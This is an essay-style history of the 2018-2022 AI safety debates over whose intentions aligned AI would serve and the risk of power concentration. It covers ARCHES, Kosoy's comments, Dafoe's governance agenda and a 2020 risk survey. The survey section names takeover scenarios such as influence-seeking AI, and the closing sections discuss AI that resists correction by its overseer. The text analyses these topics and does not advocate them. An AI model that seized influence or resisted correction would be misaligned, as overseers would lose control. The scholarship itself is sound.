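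Big companies have advantages over small ones, but the cost of coordinating employees grows faster than their number, which limits how large a company can become. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019, June) expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to loosen this limit. Part of the limit exists because employees have aims of their own, so an employer has to watch them and pay people to watch the watchers. If she could instead hire any number of AI workers who all wanted what she wanted, her company could keep growing long after a human company would have become unmanageable. Better intent alignment would therefore favour companies that are already large.

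### From one person and one machine to many of each

The most systematic objection came from Critch and Krueger (2020) in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an agenda of 29 research directions for reducing the risk of human extinction. They described people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and classified the arrangements by the number of people and then the number of systems. An employer instructing one AI assistant is single/single delegation, and an employer instructing several is single/multi. If Ana, Ben and Chloe share an assistant, that is multi/single, and if each has their own, it is multi/multi. A well-organised institution can count as a single human in this scheme, so a disciplined company or a dictatorship could be the "single" human in single/single.

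Critch and Krueger observed that most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had dealt with the single/single case. They thought this focus was understandable, since getting an AI to do what even one person wants was still difficult in many areas. But they doubted that a powerful system would stay in one person's hands for long. Outsiders would want a share of control because so much depended on the system. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they hadn't discussed this because they never really expected to succeed. The creators would also have commercial reasons to sell copies, and rival laboratories would try to build their own systems. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis.

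If the thesis is right, loyal assistants don't settle much. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe own a company together and each get one. Ana's assistant will look for a way to have the votes taken in the order that leads to expansion, while Ben's and Chloe's will work just as hard for other orders. Even though all three assistants are perfectly aligned, the company may end up worse run than when the owners did the maneuvering themselves.

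Critch and Krueger considered whether society might cope with this by ordinary means. It sometimes has, as when governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a counterexample, they cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted to cause one of the most dramatic falls in the history of financial markets. They also asked readers to imagine that in ten years' time half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and violent attempts to seize power. They didn't predict whether society would cope with AI, and argued only that it was wise to work on technical solutions before the world needed them.

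One of their routes to extinction doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Idealistic founders might set up companies run entirely by AI, perhaps to make some industry more efficient or transparent. If these companies outcompeted human-run ones and spread into mining, energy and manufacturing, they could eventually trade among themselves and no longer need people. Their waste and use of resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable, even though nobody had chosen that outcome and no single person was responsible for it.

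This danger differs from rule by a few because almost nobody gets what they want, whereas under rule by a few the ruler does. Both can arise even when every AI system obeys its principal, so solving the single/single problem removes neither. Critch and Krueger deliberately left out rule by a few. They excluded "suboptimal futures", in which humans survive without flourishing, and a permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects alive would be one. They did this partly to avoid arguing about what counts as suboptimal and partly because most readers wouldn't expect to find such futures under the heading "existential".

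Some of their remedies would hinder a would-be ruler anyway, provided that someone imposed them before he was strong enough to refuse. They wanted AI systems that could take instructions from several parties at once, so that rivals would have less reason to race for sole control. They suggested letting any member of a diverse oversight committee start shutting a system down, because one group might accept a risk to everyone to advance its own political agenda. They also warned that institutions governing AI together might collude and gain too much power over the public.

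### Critch's scores

Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) rated ten research areas by how helpful further work in them would be in preventing human extinction or something morally as bad. It also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. A high neglect score means that researchers had made less technical progress than he thought the world needed. The scores below are out of ten. The word "zero" means that the work need not involve people at all.

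| Research area | Simplest setting (people/AI systems) | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar situations | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI agents together | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
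| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning covers methods for working out what people want in a form an AI can act on, including the reward models that companies later used to train chatbots. Critch gave it 1 out of 10 because he expected businesses to fund it anyway, since they needed to understand their customers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements they would click on. He thought progress would therefore mostly bring AI products to market sooner. He extended this to alignment research in general, arguing that it brings powerful systems sooner and leaves governments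 less time to agree on treaties about them.

The three areas that involve several people average 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.75 for the four single/single areas. But interpretability, which means making an AI's reasoning understandable to humans, is a single/single area and ties for the highest score. Critch seems to have cared more about whether an area lets outsiders check and govern what AI developers do than about how many people it involves. He thought computer scientists could do the most good by showing in advance that a demand such as "AI should be fair" was technically feasible, because companies would then find the demand harder to dismiss.

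Critch called his scores entirely subjective and said he had made essentially no allowance for other researchers' judgment. He also apologised to anyone offended by his view of preference learning, and admitted to some trepidation about expressing it on the Alignment Forum. That suggests he expected a cool reception, but the site's moderators featured the post and many readers thanked him for it.

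Critch said that about half of his motivation for writing was his concern that single/single alignment would not be enough. He granted that it was a good first step and that many people, including himself, saw it as a stepping stone to larger problems. But people who built AI capabilities had also seen their work as a stepping stone to safe and useful products, and had long put off thinking about safety. Critch thought alignment researchers, who had criticized others for this, were now putting off thinking about society in the same way.

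Critch used arithmetic to explain why success with one machine might not carry over to a world full of them. Suppose people hand tasks to AI systems a million times, and each occasion has a small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. To have just a 55 percent chance of avoiding one, each occasion must be at least 99.99994 percent safe, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is about 0.55. The calculation doesn't depend on whether users have good intentions, which is why Critch worried about multiplying the machines even if most of their owners meant well.

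### Christiano's and Shah's answers to Critch

Christiano replied that there was a simple, direct reason to work on alignment, which was that AI systems might end up trying to do things nobody wants, and this would happen less often if developers could better control what their systems were trying to do. Critch had listed only two ways for alignment to help. It could serve as a metaphor for steering AI's effects on the whole world, or it could be used to build powerful AI that would make the world safe, which he described as essentially trying to take over the world. Christiano also opposed taking over the world, but he pointed out that aligned AI could do modest things too, like helping people negotiate agreements.

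Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about how companies decide when to release a product, though neither offered data. Their example was robustness, the first area in the table. Critch assumed that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, so better research brings the release forward without making the released system any safer. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed. If they do, making reliability easier to achieve should lead them to release somewhat more reliable systems. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

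Christiano expected existing institutions to handle most of the step from AI that serves one person to AI that serves many. Firms and governments could use the same alignment techniques as individuals, and AI systems representing different people could take part in markets and democracies. Institutions would need to improve to keep up, and he called improving them one of the most important things anyone could do to make the world better. But he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He was surprised that he and Critch disagreed so much, since they seemed to have similar starting points.

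This is a better reason for the division of labour than anything in the 2018 post, because it makes clear what the other job is and that it matters. It also assumes that institutions will keep representing the people they are supposed to represent. A government whose army and civil service consist of obedient machines needs its citizens' cooperation less than any previous government did. Critch instead replied that amplifying what each individual can do doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and that AI systems have to serve their users and also fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair.

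Filan, the host of AXRP, thought alignment techniques were necessary for existential safety but not sufficient. He also criticised Critch for writing as though a European privacy law had put the people of Europe in control of technology companies. In Filan's view, a company's board keeps it aligned with some interests of one part of humanity, and the European Union's rules keep it aligned with other interests of another part. This objection extends the question of whose intentions AI would serve to governments, and it suggests that regulation alone would not answer it. Filan still thought that letting many more people make demands on AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, because nearly everyone wants to survive.

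Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, saw no need to wait for research. Such companies already had to document every step of development and submit to audits, and a regulator could keep their products off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to AI companies without any new technique.

Shah reported the debate in a planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter. He liked the post, but he ranked the risks differently from Critch and was much more optimistic that governance would cope by default. He put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10 percent if people worried about the long-term future did nothing extra, because developers already had strong reasons to prevent one. Under the invented figures used earlier to compare misalignment with capture, reducing either risk is equally valuable when the chance of misalignment is roughly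 10 percent. His low estimate weakens the case for working on alignment first, unless he also thought capture unlikely.

Issue 103 of Shah's newsletter had already featured the longer agenda. It summarised the introduction and the classification of risks but skipped the 29 research directions because they would have made the summary too long, according to a comment on the forum's listing for *AI research considerations for human existential safety*. People who followed the field through the newsletter would have seen the distinction between single/single and multi/multi delegation, but not the proposals for dealing with it.

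### Kosoy's Outcome B

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, gave the clearest description of rule by a few in a comment under Critch's post. She divided progress into three parts: making AI more capable, aligning one system with one user, and aligning all systems with society. She also described three outcomes. In A, alignment with even one user fails and the future contains almost nothing that people value. In B, AI serves a small part of the population, which gains absolute power and abuses it to create an extremely unequal world. In C, both kinds of alignment succeed.

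Kosoy thought C was better than B and B was arguably better than A, though she could imagine versions of B that were worse than A. Some people, she added, might prefer B if they were willing to gamble on belonging to the elite. In her view, which problem deserved attention first depended on how hard each was, how fast people would solve it anyway, whether one had to be solved before the other, and how bad B would be for everyone outside the elite. She wasn't convinced by Critch's conclusion that society-wide alignment should come first, and asked for better arguments on each point. Hardly anyone else in the field had stated so clearly what a case for working on alignment first would have to show.

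Christiano asked how technical work on society-wide alignment would help if one group got ahead in AI, gained far more power or profit than anyone else, and used it. He also asked why that group would use whatever techniques the researchers had invented. He suspected that Critch was more worried about futures in which nobody gets what they want than about Outcome B.

The question about motives is the strongest reply in the debate, because a perfect method for combining everyone's preferences is useless against someone who doesn't want to combine them. It gives technical researchers good reason to doubt that they can do much about capture. But it is no reason to think capture unlikely, and it makes timing more important, because the people building AI are much easier to bind to a way of sharing control while they still need investors, staff and permission than after they have won.

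Kosoy answered that much would depend on how AI's abilities grow with investment. If one very expensive system ends up far ahead of the rest, whoever controls it has all the power, so it has to be democratic by design or have extremely secure rules about who may use it. If personal AI systems become as strong collectively as those of companies and governments, society can manage without a method for serving many users at once, though the systems would still have to cooperate well. If there are many powerful systems but far fewer than there are people, she expected an unregulated market to produce Outcome B. Companies and governments would turn their existing wealth into more power until nobody else mattered. Governments would then have to enforce wide access to AI, which she compared to the state's monopoly on violence because she thought AI would be the only weapon that counted.

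Christiano doubted that an AI that collects and combines everyone's wishes was a likely route to a good outcome. He thought it would probably be undesirable for such a procedure to replace the state, even where the state controlled an aligned AI. Critch replied to Kosoy's comment by referring her to his next post, about interactions between companies and machines that end in human extinction. He said these interactions accounted for most of the probability he gave to AI causing extinction. He didn't discuss Outcome B.

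He had mentioned over-centralised power in his original post, where he hoped that research on fairness would work against the premature deployment of AI that concentrated power over the whole world in one place. But he objected to that concentration on engineering grounds, because it would create a single point of failure. He also expected that AI that individuals could align would spread fairly widely, because its developers would face commercial, social and political pressure to sell it instead of hoarding it. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and welcomed work on the possibility that developers would hoard it, but said he thought this less likely.

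The field's most prominent critic of single/single alignment thought it unlikely that one group would keep the best AI for itself. That view was reasonable in 2020, but it meant that someone could agree with him completely and still spend very little time on rule by a few.

Dai, Critch, Krueger and Kosoy were all insiders. They wrote on the field's own forum or in its research agendas, and well-known researchers replied to them in detail, so it is hard to claim that the field never heard the objection. The specific danger of a minority ruling through obedient AI came up much less often in these debates. In 2018 Dai feared that power would corrupt humanity in general. Kosoy described minority rule in one comment in 2020, and Christiano questioned whether technical research could do anything about it. Yudkowsky and Russell had imagined selfish owners earlier, but in their own work and not as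 an objection to anyone else's.

Critch thought the audience was part of the problem. In a later post, *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, he reported that people in and around the readership of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's parent community, had been much harder to interest in multi/multi questions than other AI researchers with moral concerns. He labelled this as personal experience, and he is not a neutral judge of why his own arguments met resistance. Still, his account fits an exchange he had with Christiano before the post appeared. Critch complained that when he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing to add effort to, alignment researchers heard him as telling people not to work on it. Christiano answered that Critch had come pretty close to saying so. Christiano added that he wasn't claiming alignment was the most important thing to work on, although computational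 social choice would not be near the top of his own list.

### An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Participants were franker about motives in a thread from late 2022, just after the period covered here. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, many of whom worked on AI risk or funded those who did. The questioner asked why alignment researchers considered only human values and ignored those of animals. The discussion soon turned to whether aligning an AI with one person solves most of the problem of aligning it with everybody.

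The first person to reply thought the difficulty lay in aligning an AI with any particular values at all, and that one set was about as hard as another. This person guessed that researchers said "human values" mostly because it suited their audience of liberal, egalitarian people, who disliked the idea of anyone being left out and especially feared that an individual or a small group would hoard power. Had many of these people cared about animals, the person suggested, researchers would have said "humans and animals" instead. If that guess is right, researchers knew about the fear of concentrated power and chose their words to suit it, but the technique itself did nothing to address it.

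The questioner wasn't persuaded, because people's interests conflict and many people would happily use AI to hurt others, even to commit genocide. An AI aligned with such a person would be aligned against his victims. A commenter, Ben, suggested Harsanyi's theorem as a reasonable way to combine preferences once an AI could serve one person. The questioner replied that people aren't rational in the way the theorem requires, and that groups would no more agree to this than to dissolve their countries and give unlimited power to a United Nations that promised to apply it fairly.

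A commenter called Robert argued that even one person has conflicting wants. An AI that could find an outcome acceptable to every part of one person would already have done the hardest work, and going from one person to many would be a difference of degree. He distinguished this from a weaker kind of alignment, in which the AI merely doesn't kill its user and does roughly what the user intends. For the world as a whole, this would mean that humanity survives and the AI follows the wishes of at least some people. He considered this dramatically worse than what he wanted, but said he would accept it at this point.

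His distinction weakens the claim that aligning an AI with one person is most of the job. Christiano's definition requires much less than reconciling all the parts of H. An AI could satisfy it by following H's wishes as they are, and no one would learn from that how to settle a dispute between H and her neighbours.

Another participant said that if an AI did exactly what Facebook engineer number 13,882 wanted, people would "only" need that engineer to want good things for everyone. When the questioner brought up terrorists and authoritarian censors, this participant agreed that intent alignment does basically nothing about misuse. How much that mattered would depend partly on how widely the public could use AI, and on whether the first group to build a very capable system used it to stop others from building their own. The questioner worried that alignment might look solved in a narrow technical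 sense, and that companies would take this as permission to go ahead at full speed.

The most revealing comments were about why so many people accepted the premise. A commenter, Ryan, thought they held it sincerely, because many of the deepest technical problems seem to be the same whoever the AI serves. But he also called it an agreed assumption that kept the field united. He said researchers tried to avoid politics and arguments with each other about whose values an AI should follow, and as evidence he quoted Yudkowsky's 2004 price list for arguing about CEV. Another defender of the premise objected that people had argued for it at length, and said he would believe it even if it had no practical use. He added that it did have one, because it kept everyone sane and focused on the mission instead of fighting each other, and that this was a reason to promote it whether or not it was true.

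Neither man was speaking for Christiano or Leike, and both wrote after the period, so their comments can't establish why anybody left H undefined in 2018. They do describe a motive that would be hard to find in papers from the time, because a rule against quarrelling works best when nobody states it. People who follow such a rule must have some idea what they would quarrel about, so the rule counts against the view that they had never seen the question. It also makes their stated reasons less trustworthy, since people scrutinize a premise less when it helps them avoid a quarrel.

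## Whether governance research took the question up

In December 2020 Rohin Shah gave his reasons for working on how one AI system can serve one person. He thought it was an unusually clean technical problem, because researchers could work on it in advance without guessing what governments would do or how public attitudes would change. A solution would also help when many people were involved, since a group that wanted a fair AI would need a way to build one that aimed at fairness. He saw the remaining problems as a job for governments, courts, the police and competition law. He strongly supported people who worked on them, usually under the name of AI governance, and he believed Christiano's view was similar.

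Shah's argument is easier to check than a disclaimer about scope because he named who should take over the problems he set aside. His list of institutions is a little odd for one of the dangers, though, because someone who means to seize a country would first try to control the courts and police that can deal with an employer who robs pensioners.

### Christiano's map

In a 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference, Christiano divided the work of making AI go well into three branches. The first was making AI aligned, by which he meant that it tries to do what its operator wants. The second was making it competent, so that a well-meaning system makes fewer mistakes. The third was coping with AI's impacts on the world.

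If a president has a capable AI system that faithfully runs his secret police, the system is both competent and aligned with him, so whatever has gone wrong must fall under the map's third branch, coping with impacts. Shah read the map in much the same way and put Critch's problems about many people and many AI systems under that branch.

Policy work appeared in two places, one under coping with impacts and the other concerning what Christiano called the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Policy can help developers pay this tax, for instance through an agreement that stops companies from undercutting one another on safety. But if a president has already paid the tax and uses an AI that does what he wants to run his secret police, policy that makes alignment cheaper only lowers the cost of running them.

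Shah noticed that Christiano's map showed no comparable tax in the branch on coping with impacts. He attributed this to lack of space and expected the branch to need extra work too, "though it may not be technical". A technical researcher using the map to find work would therefore have found most of it under alignment.

In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that he had a "slightly narrow conception" of the alignment problem, and that his estimate of the risk excluded most of what people normally worry about. He warned that he was making the numbers up, but guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10 percent worse in expectation, and that enough good work might cut this to 5 percent. One extra researcher could perhaps contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the value of the future, which he called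 a good deal.

The same calculation applies to power concentration. Suppose that capture by a small group makes the future only 1 percent worse in expectation, that good work could halve the loss, and that each extra researcher contributes a hundredth of the improvement because hardly anyone has started. One more researcher would then improve the future by a hundredth of half a percent, again one part in 20,000. These figures are also invented, but they show that Christiano's case for joining a small field didn't favour alignment in particular. Adding a researcher to a problem a tenth the size could do just as much good if each person could solve ten times as large a share of it.

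### Dafoe and the dictator's officers

Governance researchers had described the danger before Christiano gave his talk. Dafoe (2018), who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out an agenda for the field in *AI Governance*. He wrote that AI safety deals with how people build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. He argued that governance researchers should try to ensure, among other things, that the people building and using advanced AI have the goals needed to benefit humanity, which would include the goals of a president with a secret police.

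Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe, beginning with "robust totalitarianism". Lie detection, manipulation, autonomous weapons and cheap sensors could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. The other three were war between great powers, superhuman AI that wasn't fully aligned with human values, and competition that forced everyone to keep sacrificing what they cared about to stay powerful. He didn't say the list was ranked, and elsewhere he suggested that international security might be the most important subject.

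Dafoe described how AI could make a dictatorship robust. It could help a state profile individuals, map who knows whom, and disrupt groups that work against it. The state would still need people to carry out the repression, and the consent of military officers has historically been one check on rulers. Autonomous weapons could remove that check. The leading agenda in AI governance therefore already contained the central worry about obedient machines in August 2018, and Dafoe asked researchers to study these trends and propose safeguards.

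He also considered tools that might help citizens. A personal AI adviser could make it easier for people to follow politics, and software could help them find others who shared a neglected opinion. For example, someone might promise to vote for a third-party candidate only if 40 percent of the electorate did too. But he thought good advisers might require AI with close to human-level general ability, which would probably arrive late. Rulers could therefore have AI surveillance and autonomous weapons before the public has good advisers.

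Dafoe spent fewer than three of the agenda's 53 pages on how AI could change forms of government, and about six on international security. In the part on inequality and government, he wrote only that an extensive literature existed and that researchers should review it and apply its lessons.

Dafoe thought questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if AI with general human-level abilities arrived within ten years. That makes sense for slow changes, such as the effect of unemployment on elections, but less so for a seizure of power, which might take weeks. If powerful AI arrives soon, whoever runs the government or the leading company then will have it, and the public will have had less time to prepare.

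### When safety calls for concentrated power

Governance researchers had another reason to find the question awkward, which was that some of their remedies for other dangers would concentrate power. A close race between developers tempts each to neglect safety. Dafoe suggested that leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading, since a race is probably safer when the leader is far ahead. Stopping the spread would also leave fewer people with the most powerful systems.

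He described four kinds of international body that might end a race:

- An agency that sets safety standards.
- One that also checks whether countries comply and authorises sanctions if they don't.
- One strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
- One that develops the most dangerous AI and has a monopoly on it, on the model of a 1946 proposal for atomic energy.

Each is better protected than the last against a reckless competitor, and the fourth would be by far the most useful to anybody who wanted to rule the world. Dafoe saw this, and wrote that security might require centralised control over AI development or extensive surveillance of AI projects. He asked for the arrangements that would infringe least on people's freedom. He wanted institutions that could resist hijacking, and named totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority as the two extremes to avoid. For protection, he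 looked to safeguards countries already use, including free elections, independent courts, divided powers and constitutional rights.

Those protections are sensible places to start, but some depend partly on officials who can refuse an order. A court, for example, has no soldiers of its own to enforce its rulings. Dafoe had pointed out 15 pages earlier that AI might make soldiers' consent unnecessary, but he didn't ask which protections on his list would still work in that case.

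The part of Dafoe's agenda closest to the "whose intentions" question was called "ideal governance". It covered which values people share, how to settle conflicts between them, and who should be entitled to make which decisions under which voting rules. Dafoe gave it four pages and called it the least developed part of both the document and AI governance work generally. He added that political scientists and economists already knew a great deal about designing constitutions, but that hardly anyone was applying their knowledge to AI. He thought the field should recruit them instead of trying to reinvent good government.

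In November 2018, Leike and colleagues set aside the "preference payload", the question of whose preferences AI should serve. Governance researchers were best placed to take it up, but three months earlier Dafoe had described it in his governance agenda as their least developed subject. Leike could have known this, because Dafoe thanked him and Dario Amodei among the people who had especially helped through comments, conversations or related work. The passage that sets the question aside cites three works, but not the governance agenda.

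### What governance researchers wanted from engineers

Dafoe asked technical researchers mainly for facts that would help him judge how hard governance would be. He wanted to know how safety depends on money, time, talent and computing power. If making a powerful system safe adds 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing it, companies may do it without much pressure. If it more than doubles the cost, governments may need drastic new institutions. He also wanted to know whether outsiders could verify that a developer was keeping an agreement.

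In one request that bears directly on whose intentions AI serves, Dafoe asked whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, because people without technical training could then make a political judgment about the machine's purpose. Separation might also let inspectors check those objectives without learning the developer's secrets. Leike and colleagues' preference payload suggests a similar separation, but they wanted a method that would work with any preferences, while Dafoe wanted outsiders to see which preferences a developer had put in.

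In discussing what future AI systems might be like, Dafoe also asked how far particular kinds of AI would centralise power or spread it, or favour authoritarian governments or democratic ones, and how far designers could make them do so. The second question is technical, and an engineer could have started on it by looking for designs that are less useful to a dictator. Dafoe listed the topic among strategic properties to investigate, alongside transparency and stability, but didn't develop it.

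Dafoe wrote in a footnote that AI safety and AI governance could serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work needed to build beneficial AI. But researchers in the two fields drew the boundary between them in different places. Dafoe counted reducing misuse among the goals of technical safety research, while Amodei and colleagues had listed it separately as "abuse" in 2016, and Kenton and colleagues put it outside their focus in 2021. Governance researchers did study misuse, and Dafoe's reading list included a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI from his own institute. Still, a reader of all these texts could easily conclude that misuse was mainly another field's responsibility.

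### Accidents, misuse and structure

Six months later, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, argued that analysts had concentrated too much on accidents and on misuse, such as fake videos meant to disrupt politics or drones that carry bombs. Both ideas focus attention on the last step before the harm, so people look for a careless engineer or a malicious user.

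The article added a third category, structure, for the incentives and pressures around those people. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in a crash, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but so would a company that didn't make them choose between safety and keeping the project alive.

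In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other main examples, harm also occurs without anyone wanting it. AI might help one country find another's nuclear submarines, and the second country might then feel it had to strike early in a crisis. Railway timetables may have had a similar effect in 1914. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned that AI could produce monopolies, but didn't ask who should control an AI system that works exactly as its owner intends.

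Their framework could have helped with that question. A ruler who uses obedient machines to cancel elections is misusing AI, and the usual remedies for misuse are to change a malicious person's incentives or restrict his access. This is hard when he controls access. A structural view would start earlier, with the reasons one man can cancel an election at all and the checks that disappeared when machines replaced his officials. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know what made the slope so steep than what set it off. They applied the idea to war, competition and accidents, but not to tyranny.

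They wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion and work closely with technical experts to understand the strategic properties of AI. They also wrote that international rules would need technical means of monitoring compliance. As in Dafoe's agenda, the engineers' part was mostly to explain and measure. Amanda Askell, one of the people they thanked for ideas, was two years later the first author of the Anthropic paper warning that alignment techniques could serve an oppressor.

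### A promise in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI also publicly acknowledged the danger. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to use any influence it had over highly capable AI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also stated that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Christiano was working at OpenAI when he published his definition that year, which left H undefined.

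OpenAI's founders apparently worried from the start about who would own the technology. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they chose a nonprofit because they believed a profit-seeking owner would harm the public. The letter's signatories wanted to hold OpenAI to its founding documents, so they had reason to stress this. They also quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the goal was for advanced AI to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to be the one that built it.

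Such a promise is good evidence that people had noticed the danger, but much weaker evidence that anybody was working on it. OpenAI would decide for itself what "unduly" meant, and it could change its principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later rewrote them. The promise also covered only OpenAI's use of its own influence, so it gave no protection if somebody else took over the company or used its published techniques.

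### What insiders feared in 2020

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked people who worked on AI safety or governance what they thought was most likely to go wrong. Earlier surveys had mostly gone to wider groups of AI experts (*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the results). The survey went to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 (56 percent) replied. Some of those contacted were independent, and the others worked at organisations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley.

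Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability that each of these scenarios was responsible:

| Scenario | What happens | Does the AI do what its principal wants? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control | No |
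| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity loses some influence for good | Only on paper |
| War | People fight a catastrophic war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI | Possibly |
| Misuse | One or more people deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war | Yes |
| Other | Anything else | It depends |

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, so misuse ranked about the same as each of the misalignment scenarios. "Other" was highest, at 20 percent. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, all forms of misalignment, a combined 50 percent.

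That 50 percent is hard to interpret because misalignment accounted for three of the six scenarios. Someone who knew nothing and divided 100 percent evenly among the six would also have given it 50. Individual answers were uneven, since every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. But misalignment's total might have been lower if the survey had listed it as one scenario and split misuse into terrorism, coups and permanent dictatorship.

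The survey results show that by 2020 many specialists looked beyond misalignment and put substantial weight on catastrophes in which an AI might be doing just what someone wanted. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6.

The survey is much less informative about power concentration in particular. Its "misuse" category could cover both a terrorist with a pathogen and a president with a loyal army of machines. Respondents had to decide whether a permanent dictatorship was an existential catastrophe, and then whether to count it as misuse, war or "other", depending on how the dictator had come to power. Clarke and colleagues had picked the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions, and rule by a few through obedient AI was evidently not among them.

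All the answers are conditional on a catastrophe, too. If two people both give misuse 12 percent, but one thinks the chance of any AI catastrophe is 50 percent and the other thinks it is 1 percent, the first considers a catastrophe from misuse fifty times as likely. Clarke and colleagues also didn't ask which problems people should work on. Sixty of the 135 people they contacted never replied, and at least one who did was unsure whether to count a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI might have prevented. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged this and other problems, including overlapping scenarios, and advised readers to treat the results cautiously.

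### A dozen people in Oxford

The governance side was small. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a podcast interview recorded before his agenda came out, Dafoe said that "almost a dozen" people at his centre were working on the governance problem. Their topics ranged from the Chinese AI industry to forecasting and arms races, so the number working full-time on who would control obedient AI must have been smaller still. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe described the whole field as in its infancy.

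Governance and technical researchers had close ties, so distance between them doesn't explain much. When Christiano appeared on AXRP in 2021, the host introduced him as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which housed Dafoe's centre, and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the centre. Dafoe and Christiano almost certainly knew about each other's subjects. But when people know that a capable colleague is responsible for a problem, they may be less likely to ask how much progress he has made.

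Handing a problem to a dozen people can be reasonable if they are the right people and their number is growing, but it is a poor reason to stop thinking about the problem. Shah's remarks suggest that he relied at least as much on governments and courts as on this small field. Those institutions were larger, but few of them were thinking in 2020 about armies that couldn't mutiny.

### Who would build an AI that refuses?

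Governance researchers had accepted the danger of tyranny as part of their subject before Christiano and Shah explained their division of labour, but they had barely begun to study whose values should count. Technical researchers had handed both problems to them in general terms, mostly without listing the results they expected. This is about what one would expect of two young fields, and it supports the view that people had seen the problem. It also left a gap in work that needed both fields at once.

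To build an AI system that obeys its government in ordinary matters but won't help anybody seize power illegally, someone first has to decide which orders it should refuse. An order to arrest an opposition leader may be part of a coup, or the leader may have taken bribes, and a constitutional lawyer is better placed than an engineer to write down the difference. An engineer then has to train the system to recognise the difference when the person giving the order lies about it, and test whether clever lies can get it to obey an order it should refuse.

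The hardest part is keeping the refusal in place. Dafoe's list of properties that safe AI should have includes corrigibility, which means that a system stays open to correction by its human overseer. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, because the first version of any system will probably contain mistakes. But if the overseer is a would-be dictator, he can use corrections to remove the refusal. A system that resists him might also resist an honest overseer who is trying to fix a real fault. The obvious compromise is to require several independent people to approve such a change. That takes a law specifying who they are and secure engineering to prevent anyone from bypassing them.

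Dafoe asked for "governance safeguards" against rulers who no longer need their officers, but not for machines that could refuse orders as officers had. Leike and colleagues treated the question of when an agent should disobey as part of the "preference payload", which they left outside the scope of their method. Critch and Krueger came closer in 2020 by proposing that any member of a diverse committee should be able to start shutting a system down, although they had set dictatorship itself aside. Researchers did not address AI-enabled coups directly until after 2021. Before then, an engineer who wanted to build an AI that refused to join a coup would have found the reason in Dafoe's agenda and many of the tools in Leike's, but neither Dafoe nor Leike and colleagues had assigned that work to anyone.

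## How the reasons compare with what happened after 2021

Researchers who put off asking whose intentions AI would serve assumed three things: that alignment was the harder problem and would stay unsolved for a long time, that the question could wait without becoming harder, and that developers could keep building systems without saying whose intentions those systems served. Events since 2021 test all three assumptions, though a fair judgment has to allow for what people could have known at the time.

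### Alignment is still unsolved

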